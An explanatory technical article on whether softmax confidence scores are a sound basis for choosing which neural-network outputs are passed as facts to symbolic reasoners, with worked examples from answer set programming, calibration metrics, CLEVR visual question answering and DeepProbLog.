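# Does Softmax Confidence Show Which Neural Features Are Reliable Enough for Symbolic Inference?

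## What it means for a network's confidence to decide which facts a reasoner sees

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules. In one common design, the network turns raw data such as a photograph into discrete facts, and a logic program then works out what follows from them. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet), which reviews work up to mid-2026, calls this pattern "neuro → symbolic extraction".

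The design is weakest where the network passes facts to the logic program, because networks make mistakes and the program treats every fact it receives as true. A single misread feature can make the conclusion wrong even when the rules are perfect. A feature here is a discrete property that the network reads off the data, such as a digit or the presence of a pedestrian. Most classifiers output a softmax confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, which takes no extra computation. Many designers therefore use it to decide which features reach the reasoner, or how much each one counts. Researchers disagree about whether it is suited to this. Some filter out features with low confidence, some would rather pass on every probability, some want a better score than softmax, and some doubt that any score of this kind can show what a learned symbol means.

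### From a card to a conclusion

In *FFNSL*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021) tested their system on a simple card game. Four players each play one card, and the highest card in the suit that player 1 led wins the trick. The system receives a picture of each card played, and a neural network classifies each picture as one of the 52 cards in the deck.

For each picture the network's last layer produces 52 raw scores, called logits, one per card. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one means stronger support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

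$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_i$ is positive and together they add up to 1. With only three classes and some invented logits, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Class | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of hearts | 4 | 54.6 | 0.844 |
| Ten of diamonds | 2 | 7.4 | 0.114 |
| Jack of hearts | 1 | 2.7 | 0.042 |

The ten of hearts has the highest probability, 0.844, which is the softmax confidence of the prediction. A lookup step then turns this class into a logical fact, `card(1,10,hearts)`, meaning that player 1 played the ten of hearts. This step discards the other two probabilities, and also the 0.844 unless the designer stores it separately.

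The fact belongs to a logic program in the language of answer set programming (ASP). Lifschitz (2008), in *What Is Answer Set Programming?*, describes ASP as a form of declarative programming for difficult search problems. The programmer writes down what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Cunnington and colleagues have their system learn the rules of the game from examples, but a hand-written version could run as follows:

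```
follows(P) :- card(1,R1,S), card(P,R,S).
beaten(P)  :- card(P,R,S), card(Q,R2,S), higher(R2,R).
winner(P)  :- follows(P), not beaten(P).
```

The sign `:-` reads as "if", a comma as "and", and capital letters stand for any value. So player P follows suit if P's card has the same suit as player 1's; P is beaten if somebody played a higher card of P's suit; and P wins if P follows suit and is not beaten. In ASP, `not` means that the program contains no evidence for the statement, which is weaker than a proof that the statement is false.

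Suppose the four cards are the ten of hearts, the jack of hearts, the four of clubs and the eight of spades. The solver returns an answer set, which is a set of facts that satisfies every rule and contains only facts the program supports. This program has exactly one answer set, and it includes `winner(2)`. Other programs can have several. For example, the choice rule `{card(3,4,clubs); card(3,5,clubs)} = 1.` makes the solver pick exactly one option, and each pick can lead to a different answer set. A constraint, which is a rule with nothing to the left of `:-`, eliminates any answer set that satisfies the conditions on its right.

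Suppose the network misclassifies player 1's ten of hearts as the ten of diamonds. Player 1 then appears to have led diamonds, and because nobody else has played one, the solver returns player 1 as the winner. If the network had instead mistaken the four of clubs for the five of clubs, the solver would still have returned the correct winner. How much a mistake matters depends on the rules of the game, and the network's confidence score contains no information about them.

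The same division of labour is still used for much richer inputs. In the systems behind *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), vision networks turn a picture into a scene graph, which is a structured description of it. A translation step rewrites the graph as ASP facts, and a fixed set of rules derives the answer to a question about the picture.

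### Gates, weights and whole distributions

A confidence gate passes a feature to the reasoner only if its score reaches a threshold. Machine-learning researchers study the same mechanism as selective classification. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier $h$ paired with a scoring function $g$. The system outputs $h(x)$ when $g(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, and abstains otherwise. If the score is softmax confidence, $g(x)$ is the largest $p_i$.

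Withholding low-confidence facts from a logic program can lead it to a false conclusion. Cunnington and colleagues give a worked example in which the network reads all four cards of the trick above correctly, with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94. A gate at 0.93 removes the jack of hearts and the four of clubs. The program then has no evidence that anyone beat the ten of hearts, so `not beaten(1)` holds and player 1 wins. This conclusion is false even though every fact that passed the gate is true. A designer can prevent this by adding a rule that requires all four cards before the program names a winner, but then the program gives no answer for this trick.

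Confidence weighting keeps every predicted feature but gives the confident ones more influence. Cunnington and colleagues use it while learning rules. They calculate a weight for each trick by taking the lowest of its four confidences, here 0.80, multiplying it by 100, rounding down and adding 1, which gives 81. The learner then searches for the rules with the lowest total of rule length plus the weights of all the examples the rules fail to explain. Leaving a trick unexplained adds its weight to this total, so when examples conflict, the learner tends to leave the low-confidence ones unexplained.

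The remaining option is to pass the whole distribution to the reasoner. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2020) treats the network's output as probabilities over the possible facts, and illustrates this with the sum of two handwritten digits. Each image becomes a choice among ten digits, and the probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations that lead to it. If the first image is a 0 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, and the second is a 0 with probability 0.4 and a 1 with probability 0.6, then the sum is 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

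Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write the general form as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $c$ runs over every possible combination of features (they call them concepts), $K$ is the set of rules and $y$ is the conclusion. One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Given an image for which the network outputs 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treating the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Nothing gets thrown away in this approach, but the number of combinations grows fast. Two digits have 100 and four card pictures have more than seven million, if the system considers every card for every picture.

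Real systems mix filtering by confidence with weighting by confidence. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) sets a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the network's top scores on validation data. Every class that reaches the threshold goes into a choice rule, so the solver may receive several candidates for the same object, each with a penalty that rises as its score falls. If no class reaches the threshold, the system keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring classes.

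### Four questions inside the word "reliable"

A designer who calls a feature reliable could mean any of four things, and a score can measure one of them well and another badly.

The conclusion depends on whether the prediction is right, which nobody knows when the prediction is used. Confidence is a substitute for that knowledge, and we can measure how good a substitute it is only over many predictions with known answers.

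*Does the stated confidence match the accuracy?* This property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

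$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case with nine animal pictures, three classes (cat, dog and toad) and five bins. The two lowest bins are empty. The other three look like this:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share of the nine |
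|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51 wrong, 0.58 right | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63 wrong, 0.64 right, 0.70 right, 0.78 right | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83 right, 0.85 right, 0.92 wrong | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.104 (before rounding). Most of it comes from the top bin, where the network is overconfident. With ten bins instead of five, and each upper edge belonging to the bin below it, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.176. ECE values from small samples, or from papers that bin differently, are therefore hard to compare.

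Ranking quality is how consistently right predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for error detection, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Six of the predictions for Pavlovic's nine pictures are right and three are wrong, which gives 18 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/18, or 0.61.

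AUROC summarizes the whole ordering, but a designer who has to pick a threshold needs more detail. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) defines the two relevant quantities: coverage, the fraction of predictions that the gate accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among the accepted ones. Lowering the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve. For the nine pictures, the most confident prediction, at 0.92, is a dog that the network labelled a toad. A gate at 0.9 would accept only that prediction, for a selective risk of 100 percent. Accepting the top three lowers the risk to 33 percent, and accepting the top six lowers it to 17 percent, the lowest point on the curve. Accepting all nine raises it back to 33 percent.

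The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of these risks as the gate admits one more prediction at a time, and lower is better. Here it is 0.37. Even a score that ranked all six correct predictions first would give 0.08, because the other three predictions are wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) traces the area to two factors, the network's base error rate and the ranking quality of the score. A more accurate network can therefore have a better curve without ranking its predictions any better, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives this as its reason for relying on AUROC instead.

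The area also weights confident errors heavily. One error, the dog labelled as a toad, accounts for 0.31 of the 0.37 because it ranks first by confidence and so counts in every average. Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive and propose a modified area without it. For symbolic inference, the weighting is arguably less of a flaw, because confident errors are the ones a gate lets through.

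A network can be perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, or poorly calibrated but perfect at ranking them. Suppose a network outputs a confidence of 0.9 for every input and is right 90 percent of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are tied. It is useless as a gate, since any threshold up to 0.9 accepts everything, including the errors, and any higher threshold accepts nothing. Suppose a second network has the same accuracy, but its confidence is 0.65 whenever it is right and 0.55 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE with ten bins is 0.37, which is very poor, but a gate at 0.6 accepts all its right predictions and none of its wrong ones.

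Recalibrating a network may therefore do nothing to improve a gate. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the gate accepts exactly the same predictions at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, can slightly change the order of inputs because each input's confidence depends on all its logits, not just the largest. Rabanser and Papernot describe its benefit for selective classification as limited.

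The property a designer needs therefore depends on how the system uses the score. A gate with a threshold tuned on labelled data mainly needs good ranking. If the designer instead picks 0.95 because one error in twenty is tolerable, the gate also needs calibration. Confidence weighting depends on the size of the numbers, because a weight of 81 and a weight of 66 can lead the learner to different rules. Passing on the whole distribution is the most demanding use, because the system multiplies and adds the probabilities of every class, while ECE checks only the top one. Pavlovic describes a stricter standard, multi-class calibration, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. It requires that among all inputs for which the network outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, for example, the three classes occur in those proportions.

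A symbol may not mean what the person who wrote the rules intended. Marconato and colleagues use the example of the car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If its designers train the network only on whether the car should stop, the `red_light` output can come to respond to pedestrians as well, and the car will still stop whenever it should. They call such cases reasoning shortcuts. A high `red_light` score then shows that the output is strongly active, but not whether it is responding to a red light or a pedestrian. This is much less of a concern for the card game, where Cunnington and colleagues start with a network already trained to recognise each card's suit and rank.

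### When the input changes

Each of these measurements describes a score on a particular dataset. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it now receives. Cunnington and colleagues create it deliberately by training the card network on a standard deck and then replacing some of the pictures with cards from other decks, and by rotating handwritten digits 90 degrees clockwise. They warn that a network may be wrong with high confidence under such shifts. Rabanser and Papernot write that both calibration and ranking typically get worse under shift, so a threshold that worked on validation data can fail without any visible sign. Gogulapati chooses thresholds with a statistical bound on the error rate, but the bound assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration data, so it offers no guarantee under shift.

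Part of the difficulty is that a network can be uncertain in more than one way. It may be unsure whether a smudged card is the ten of hearts or the ten of diamonds. Cunnington and colleagues call this uncertainty along the boundary between classes aleatoric. Given a photograph of a bus ticket, the network may be unsure whether the input belongs to any of the classes at all, which they call epistemic uncertainty. (Many authors define the terms differently, using aleatoric for noise that no amount of data would remove and epistemic for ignorance that more data would reduce.) Cunnington and colleagues argue that softmax outputs often capture only the uncertainty between classes.

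This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we subtract 10 from each logit in the card example, giving −6, −8 and −9, the confidence in the ten of hearts is still 0.844, even though the support for every class has fallen sharply. The probabilities of the known cards must add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

A shifted input is not always a foreign one. A good feature extractor would correctly read the ten of hearts from an unfamiliar deck, but no card label is correct for the bus ticket. One partial remedy for foreign inputs is to give the network a class for them. Cunnington and colleagues train their crop-disease network on pictures that include an extra class of unrelated backgrounds, and their system generates no example for the rule learner when the network predicts that class. This should work for inputs that resemble the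 backgrounds in the training set, but there is no particular reason to expect it to work for others.

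## The case for filtering features by confidence

The argument for a confidence gate is that a wrong fact can spoil the conclusion, while a missing one often does less damage and can be supplied later. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) suggests passing uncertain cases to a human expert, and a robot can take another picture. If wrong facts do much more harm than missing ones, a designer should withhold any feature that is too likely to be wrong. Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for doing this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, and theorists still use it as the benchmark. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves that a newer method based on density ratios can reproduce Chow's rule.

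### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a wrong fact costs $w$, a withheld fact costs $h$, and a right fact costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the network's prediction is right. Passing the fact on has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, and withholding it costs $h$ whatever the truth is. Passing is therefore at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)\,w \le h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{h}{w}$$

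With $w = 10$ and $h = 1$, the threshold is 0.9. The gate would withhold the ten of hearts from the card game, at 0.844, because passing it has an expected loss of 1.56 and withholding it has a loss of 1. It would pass a card at 0.95, with an expected loss of 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $w$ to $h$. It is 0.5 if a wrong fact is twice as bad as a missing one and 0.99 if a wrong fact is a hundred times as bad. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0 and the gate should pass everything.

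This argument requires $p$ to be the true chance of being right, but a softmax confidence is only an estimate. Suppose a network outputs 0.92 for each of 100 predictions, and only 80 are right. A gate at 0.9 passes them all, and the 20 errors give a loss of 200, twice the loss from withholding all 100. Underconfidence also adds loss, but less. If the network outputs 0.85 for predictions that are right 97 percent of the time, the gate withholds each one at a loss of 1, when passing it would have an expected loss of 0.3.

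The condition is a little weaker than it looks, because the gate's decision depends only on which side of the threshold $p$ is on. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, note that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. They use this observation to avoid estimating probabilities. Their method trains one yes-or-no classifier per class, weighting its two kinds of error so that the ideal classifier outputs yes only when that class has a probability above the threshold. For any threshold above 0.5, at most one ideal classifier can output yes, and if none does, the system abstains. The same observation offers some reassurance to a designer who keeps the softmax score, since a network that outputs 0.97 when it should output 0.93 still gets the decision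 right at a threshold of 0.9.

Accurate probabilities also let a designer estimate the error rate without labels. If 1,000 features pass the gate with a mean probability of 0.97, about 30 of them are wrong. Chow showed more generally that the optimal rule's error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold.

A single threshold for every feature also assumes that the score is equally trustworthy everywhere and that every wrong fact does equal harm. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds can work better when a network is more accurate on some classes than on others, though setting them takes more data. The second assumption was false even in the card game, where misreading player 1's ten of hearts changed the winner but misreading the four of clubs did not. Separate thresholds would help here too, but the designer would have to know in advance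 which features matter most.

### Admitting more than one candidate

A gate can also pass several classes for the same object and let the reasoner choose among them. Suppose each admitted class adds a penalty $d$, for solver time and ambiguity, and leaving out the true class adds a penalty $w$. Admitting a class with probability $p_i$ avoids an expected penalty of $p_i w$, so it is worthwhile when $p_i \ge d/w$. With $d = 1$ and $w = 10$, the threshold is 0.1, so the gate would admit the ten of hearts (0.844) and the ten of diamonds (0.114) but not the jack of hearts (0.042).

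The optimal rule in Ha (1997), *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, admits every class whose probability is above a threshold, or the most probable class if none is. No other rule that admits the same number of classes on average leaves out the true class less often. In tests on handwritten digits, using probabilities from a neural network, the rule also did better than two rules of thumb.

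The visual question answering pipeline of Eiter and colleagues has a similar gate. They tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Each scene comes with questions such as "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" CLEVR supplies each question both in English and as a small program. The pipeline translates the program into ASP facts, so it avoids errors from parsing English.

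The visual side begins with YOLOv3, an object detector, which draws a box around each object and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each of 96 classes. Each class combines one of two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes, as in "large red metal cylinder". Each box also has its own score, and the pipeline discards boxes that score below a fixed threshold of 0.25 or 0.50.

The gate on classes comes next. Its threshold is

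$$\theta = \max(\mu - \alpha\sigma,\ 0)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the top class scores on the validation data, and the designer chooses $\alpha$. Unlike Chow's threshold, $\theta$ depends on how the network scores its predictions and has no direct link to the cost of an error. It adapts to the quality of the network. To take some invented figures, a well-trained detector with $\mu = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ has a threshold of 0.85 when $\alpha = 2$, and usually only one class will reach it. A poor detector with $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.25$ has a threshold of 0.1, which lets in several. Raising $\alpha$ to 2.5 would take the poor detector's threshold to 0, and all 96 classes would pass. In the experiments, the fallback when no class reached the threshold was to keep the single best one, which makes the gate the same as Ha's rule except for how it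 sets the threshold.

The penalty for picking a surviving class is $\min(-1000 \ln s,\ 5000)$, where $s$ is the class's score. Eiter and colleagues give the example of a scene with one red cylinder that the network takes for a blue one, and the question "What shape is the red object?" If the scores are 0.7 for blue and 0.25 for red, a simplified version of the program would contain:

```
{object(1,cylinder,blue); object(1,cylinder,red)} = 1.
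:~ object(1,cylinder,blue). [357,1]
:~ object(1,cylinder,red).  [1386,1]
:- not ans(_).
```

The sign `:~` marks a weak constraint, which adds a penalty to an answer set instead of eliminating it. The last line eliminates any answer set that contains no answer. Blue has the lower penalty, but picking it leaves no red object to ask about and so no answer. The solver therefore picks red and correctly returns "cylinder". A gate that kept only the top class would have discarded red and left the solver with no answer.

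When several combinations remain, the solver selects the one with the lowest total penalty. Because the penalties are logarithmic, this is the combination with the highest product of scores, as long as no penalty reaches the cap of 5000. The cap applies only to classes that score below about 0.007.

The solver can override the network here because the question contains information about the picture. CLEVR questions always have exactly one answer, so a question about the red object is good evidence that the scene contains one. If a user asked about a red object in a scene without one, the same mechanism could produce an answer by selecting an unlikely class.

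### Accuracy and speed on CLEVR

Eiter and colleagues trained the detector for 25, 50 or 200 epochs (passes through the training images) to get networks of different quality, and ran 15,000 questions through each version. Their deterministic encoding keeps only the top class for each box, and their non-deterministic encoding uses the gate just described. They compared both with NeurASP, which puts all 96 classes into every choice rule, and with DeepProbLog, which connects network outputs to a probabilistic version of the Prolog language. DeepProbLog could not handle scenes with varying numbers of objects, so they ran its underlying reasoner, ProbLog, instead. ProbLog could not process all 96 classes on their hardware, so they gave it only the top three for each box.

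With a box threshold of 0.25, the results for the weakest and strongest detectors were:

| System | 25 epochs: correct / wrong / no answer (%) | Time (s) | 200 epochs: correct / wrong / no answer (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class only | 64.4 / 17.6 / 18.0 | 84 | 97.0 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 87 |
| Gate, α = 0.5 | 74.1 / 12.3 / 13.6 | 112 | 96.9 / 1.0 / 2.1 | 130 |
| Gate, α = 2 | 84.1 / 13.5 / 2.4 | 154 | 96.9 / 1.0 / 2.1 | 130 |
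| NeurASP, all classes | 86.1 / 13.9 / 0.0 | 9,149 | 98.5 / 1.5 / 0.0 | 4,364 |
| ProbLog, top three | 83.8 / 14.5 / 1.7 | 6,235 | 98.3 / 1.1 / 0.5 | 6,463 |

The clearest advantage of the gate is speed. With the weakest detector and $\alpha = 2$, it took about a hundredth of a second per question, compared with 0.6 seconds for NeurASP, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The gate can become much slower if it lets too many features through. At $\alpha = 2.5$, the total time with the same detector rose from 154 to 3,656 seconds, though it hardly changed with the two better detectors.

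Extra candidates helped when the detector was poor. Going from the top class alone to the gate at $\alpha = 2$ raised correct answers by almost 20 points. Within the gated system, loosening the threshold from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 2$ cut unanswered questions by 11.2 points, raising correct answers by 10.0 points and wrong ones by only 1.2. The tighter gate had mostly been excluding candidates that the solver could have used to answer correctly. With the best detector, $\alpha$ made no difference, and the deterministic encoding scored slightly higher than the non-deterministic one, at 97.01 percent against 96.94, although Eiter and colleagues write that the non-deterministic encoding did better in every setting.

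NeurASP always got the most questions right. It also gave more wrong answers than the gated system at $\alpha = 2$, because it almost never left a question unanswered. We can compare the two by applying Chow's penalties to whole answers instead of single facts. With the best detector, the gate produced 0.44 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than NeurASP and 2.02 more unanswered ones. The gate is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4.6 times the penalty for no answer. With the weakest detector, the break-even ratio is about 6.6. At the ratio of 10 used above, the gate beats NeurASP in both cases, although ProbLog narrowly beats the gate with the best detector. ProbLog's input was also filtered, since it received only three classes per box.

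Results from varying the confidence threshold on bounding boxes are evidence against strict filtering. This threshold removes whole objects detected with low confidence. For the weakest detector, raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 increased precision (the share of detections that are correct) from 84 to 97 percent, but reduced recall (the share of real objects detected) from 71 to 44 percent. With the deterministic encoding, correct answers then fell from 64 to 42 percent, and wrong answers rose from 18 to 30 percent, even though the facts that reached the solver were more reliable. The gated encoding with $\alpha = 2$ lost only 1.4 points. Eiter and colleagues conclude that too much selectivity in object detection is counterproductive, and given these figures, a designer can't assume that leaving out a fact does little harm.

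These experiments support filtering by confidence in general more than filtering by softmax confidence in particular. YOLOv3's class scores don't form a probability distribution, and Eiter and colleagues had to rescale them to sum to at most 1 for ProbLog. The images are also synthetic, and the objects are easy to tell apart.

The group's more recent work uses real photographs. *Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning* (Eiter, Hadl and colleagues, 2025) presents GS-VQA, in which a language model reads the question and general-purpose vision models look only for the kinds of object it mentions, in effect filtering objects by relevance to the question. The extended abstract describes neither a confidence threshold nor penalties, and the scene enters the logic program as plain facts. In one example, asked what a person in a photograph is in front of, the program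 derives both "glove" and "sky", but only "sky" is the expected answer. Penalties based on the vision model's scores would have given the solver a way to rank the two. GS-VQA answered 36.2 percent of 500 questions correctly, but the task is so much harder than CLEVR that one cannot tell from this figure whether dropping the threshold was a mistake.

### A robot that looks again

Withholding a fact does the least harm when the system can gather better evidence. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, build a planner around this idea for a simulated robot arm that stacks household objects on a table. A neural network outputs a probability for each possible relation in the scene, such as "object 1 is on object 2" or "nothing is on object 3". The planner treats a relation as true if its probability is above 0.7, as false if it is below 0.3,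 and as uncertain in between. If an uncertain relation matters for the plan, the robot moves the camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, and the network evaluates the scene again. Otherwise the planner works out a sequence of actions from the relations it has classified as true or false.

The network calculates each probability with a sigmoid, $e^z/(e^z + 1)$. This is the same as a softmax over two classes with logits $z$ and 0, so the planner is in effect using softmax confidence on a series of yes-or-no questions. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.7 is right when acting on a wrong relation is about 3.3 times as bad as looking again.

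Wu and Yu ran 50 trials on each of three tasks. The robot succeeded in 94 percent of trials on a simple stack, 90 percent on a deeper one, and 88 percent on a task that combined clearing one object with stacking others. DESPOT, an established planner for situations in which the true state is uncertain, succeeded in 86, 78 and 76 percent, or four to six fewer trials per task. Looking again explains less than half of the robot's average lead. Without it, the robot's average success rate fell from 90.7 to 86.0 percent, still above DESPOT's 80.0. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and Yu put the loss from removing it at 15 percent. In a separate test with more varied objects, looking again raised success from 78 to 88 percent, a difference of five trials out of 50.

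They also varied the threshold:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 82.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Extra looks per task | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

This is good evidence that a moderate gate helps and that a strict one can be worse than a lax one. The best threshold depends on the setting, and with the more varied objects it was 0.6. Wu and Yu also derive a formula for the best threshold, but it is a much worse guide than the sweep. They report that it gives 0.73, close to the threshold they used, but the formula is approximately $1/b$, which is 0.21 with their fitted value of $b = 4.73$. The formula also assumes that success keeps rising with the threshold, while the table shows it falling after 0.7.

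Wu and Yu report an ECE of 0.073 over roughly 10,000 predictions, and a gap of 0.142 in the worst confidence bin. These figures are respectable, but they pool all the relations together, and the relation that matters most for stacking is rare. Only 1,923 of the 426,222 relations in their evaluation by type, or about 0.5 percent, concern whether one object is on another, so poor calibration on these would barely change the pooled ECE. There is some reason to worry, since only 48 percent of the "on" relations that the network labels as true are correct (at a labelling threshold of 0.5), and Wu and Yu attribute most of the robot's remaining failures to ambiguous "on" predictions. Measuring calibration for that relation alone would be a much better way to judge whether 0.7 is a safe threshold for stacking.

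Their convergence theorem is meant to guarantee that the robot will not keep looking forever. It assumes that each look reduces the total uncertainty $U$ by the same fraction $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of Eiter and colleagues), so that after $k$ looks

$$U_k = U_0\,(1-\alpha)^k$$

The process stops when $U_k$ falls below $1 - \tau + \epsilon$, where $\tau$ is the planning threshold and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the ECE. Wu and Yu measured an average $\alpha$ of 0.287 over 20 test runs. It fell only from 0.30 on the first look to 0.28 on the third, so treating $\alpha$ as constant is a reasonable approximation in their simulator. With $U_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, two looks reduce the uncertainty to 0.245, which is below the cutoff of 0.3 for $\tau = 0.7$ if we ignore $\epsilon$.

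Wu and Yu's formula implies that poor calibration makes fewer looks necessary, although they present the theorem as a link between calibration and planning and say that more are needed. A larger $\epsilon$ raises the target level at which the process may stop, so the number of looks goes down. With an ECE of 0.25, the target would be 0.55, and a robot starting at 0.5 would not need to look at all. The proof does not include $\epsilon$.

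A more basic limitation is that $U$ comes from the network's own probabilities. If a closer look makes the network more confident in a wrong answer, $U$ falls and the process still converges. The theorem therefore guarantees that the robot will eventually be confident enough to act, but the evidence that it is usually right when it acts has to come from the trials. All the trials were simulated, and Wu and Yu warn that the calibration may not carry over to real camera images, which can include reflections, changing light and transparent objects.

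## The case for passing every probability to the reasoner

Supporters of probabilistic inference want the reasoner to receive the whole softmax distribution, because a gate that sets aside doubtful facts discards information the reasoner could have used. A robot that can look again loses little this way, but many systems get only one look. When a network splits its probability between a 3 and an 8, it has nearly ruled out the other eight digits, and the rules may be able to determine which of the two is correct.

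### Two digits and a parity code

Suppose a form contains two handwritten digits, A and B, and a printed code showing whether their sum is odd or even. The code is right 95 percent of the time, whatever the digits are, so a rule that relies on it is 95 percent reliable. The network gives A a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being an 8. B is certainly a 2, and the code is "even".

A gate at 0.9 withholds A, so the reasoner has nothing to add to B and returns no sum. A system that takes the top class for each digit returns 3 + 2 = 5. Probabilistic inference considers both readings of A, together with the chance that the code is wrong:

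| Digit A | Sum | Code is | Code reads | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | right | odd | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.5225 |
| 3 | 5 | wrong | even | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275 |
| 8 | 10 | right | even | 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275 |
| 8 | 10 | wrong | odd | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 |

Since the code is "even", only the second and third rows are still possible. Their probabilities add up to 0.455, and a sum of 10 accounts for 0.4275 of that, or about 94 percent. The network gave the 3 a slightly higher probability, but the code is much stronger evidence.

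Suppose the network is overconfident and gives the 3 a probability of 0.999. The second row becomes 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.04995 and the third becomes 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, so the answer goes back to 5, with a probability of about 98 percent. If images like this one show a 3 only 55 percent of the time, the true probability of 5 is still 6 percent. The answer changes to 5 once the network's confidence in the 3 passes 0.95, because the network's evidence then outweighs the code's. Probabilistic inference therefore also needs good probabilities, for the runner-up as well as the top class. If the 0.45 had gone to a 5 instead of an 8, both candidate sums would have been odd and the code could not have distinguished them.

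The example is a stronger argument against keeping only the top class than against filtering in general. A gate that admits several candidates, like the one Eiter and colleagues used on CLEVR, could keep both the 3 and the 8. A solver that weighed them against the code would then also choose 10.

### Adding up the possibilities

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended ProbLog, the probabilistic version of Prolog from the CLEVR comparison. The form above could be written like this:

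```
0.55::a(3); 0.45::a(8).
0.95::code_right.
sum(S)    :- a(X), S is X+2.
code_even :- code_right, sum(10).
code_even :- \+ code_right, sum(5).
```

The first line is a choice between two readings, and `\+` means "not". ProbLog treats each line with probabilities as a separate random choice and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to a conclusion, as in the table above.

DeepProbLog lets a network's softmax layer supply the numbers on a line like the first one. To answer a query, it gathers the relevant facts and rules and runs the network on the images they mention. It then rewrites the facts and rules as a single logical formula and compiles this into a circuit that multiplies probabilities for "and" and adds them for "or". The compiler arranges the circuit so that the alternatives it adds never overlap.

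The circuit can also calculate how much the conclusion depends on each feature. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player wins if a ball is red or at least one of two coins shows heads. The ball is red with probability 0.5, and the network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being heads, so the player wins with probability 0.96. The derivative of that probability is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability and 0.05 with respect to the second's, so a small error in the first changes the result eight times as much as an equal error in the second. DeepProbLog uses these derivatives in training, so a network can learn to read coins from examples labelled only as wins or losses.

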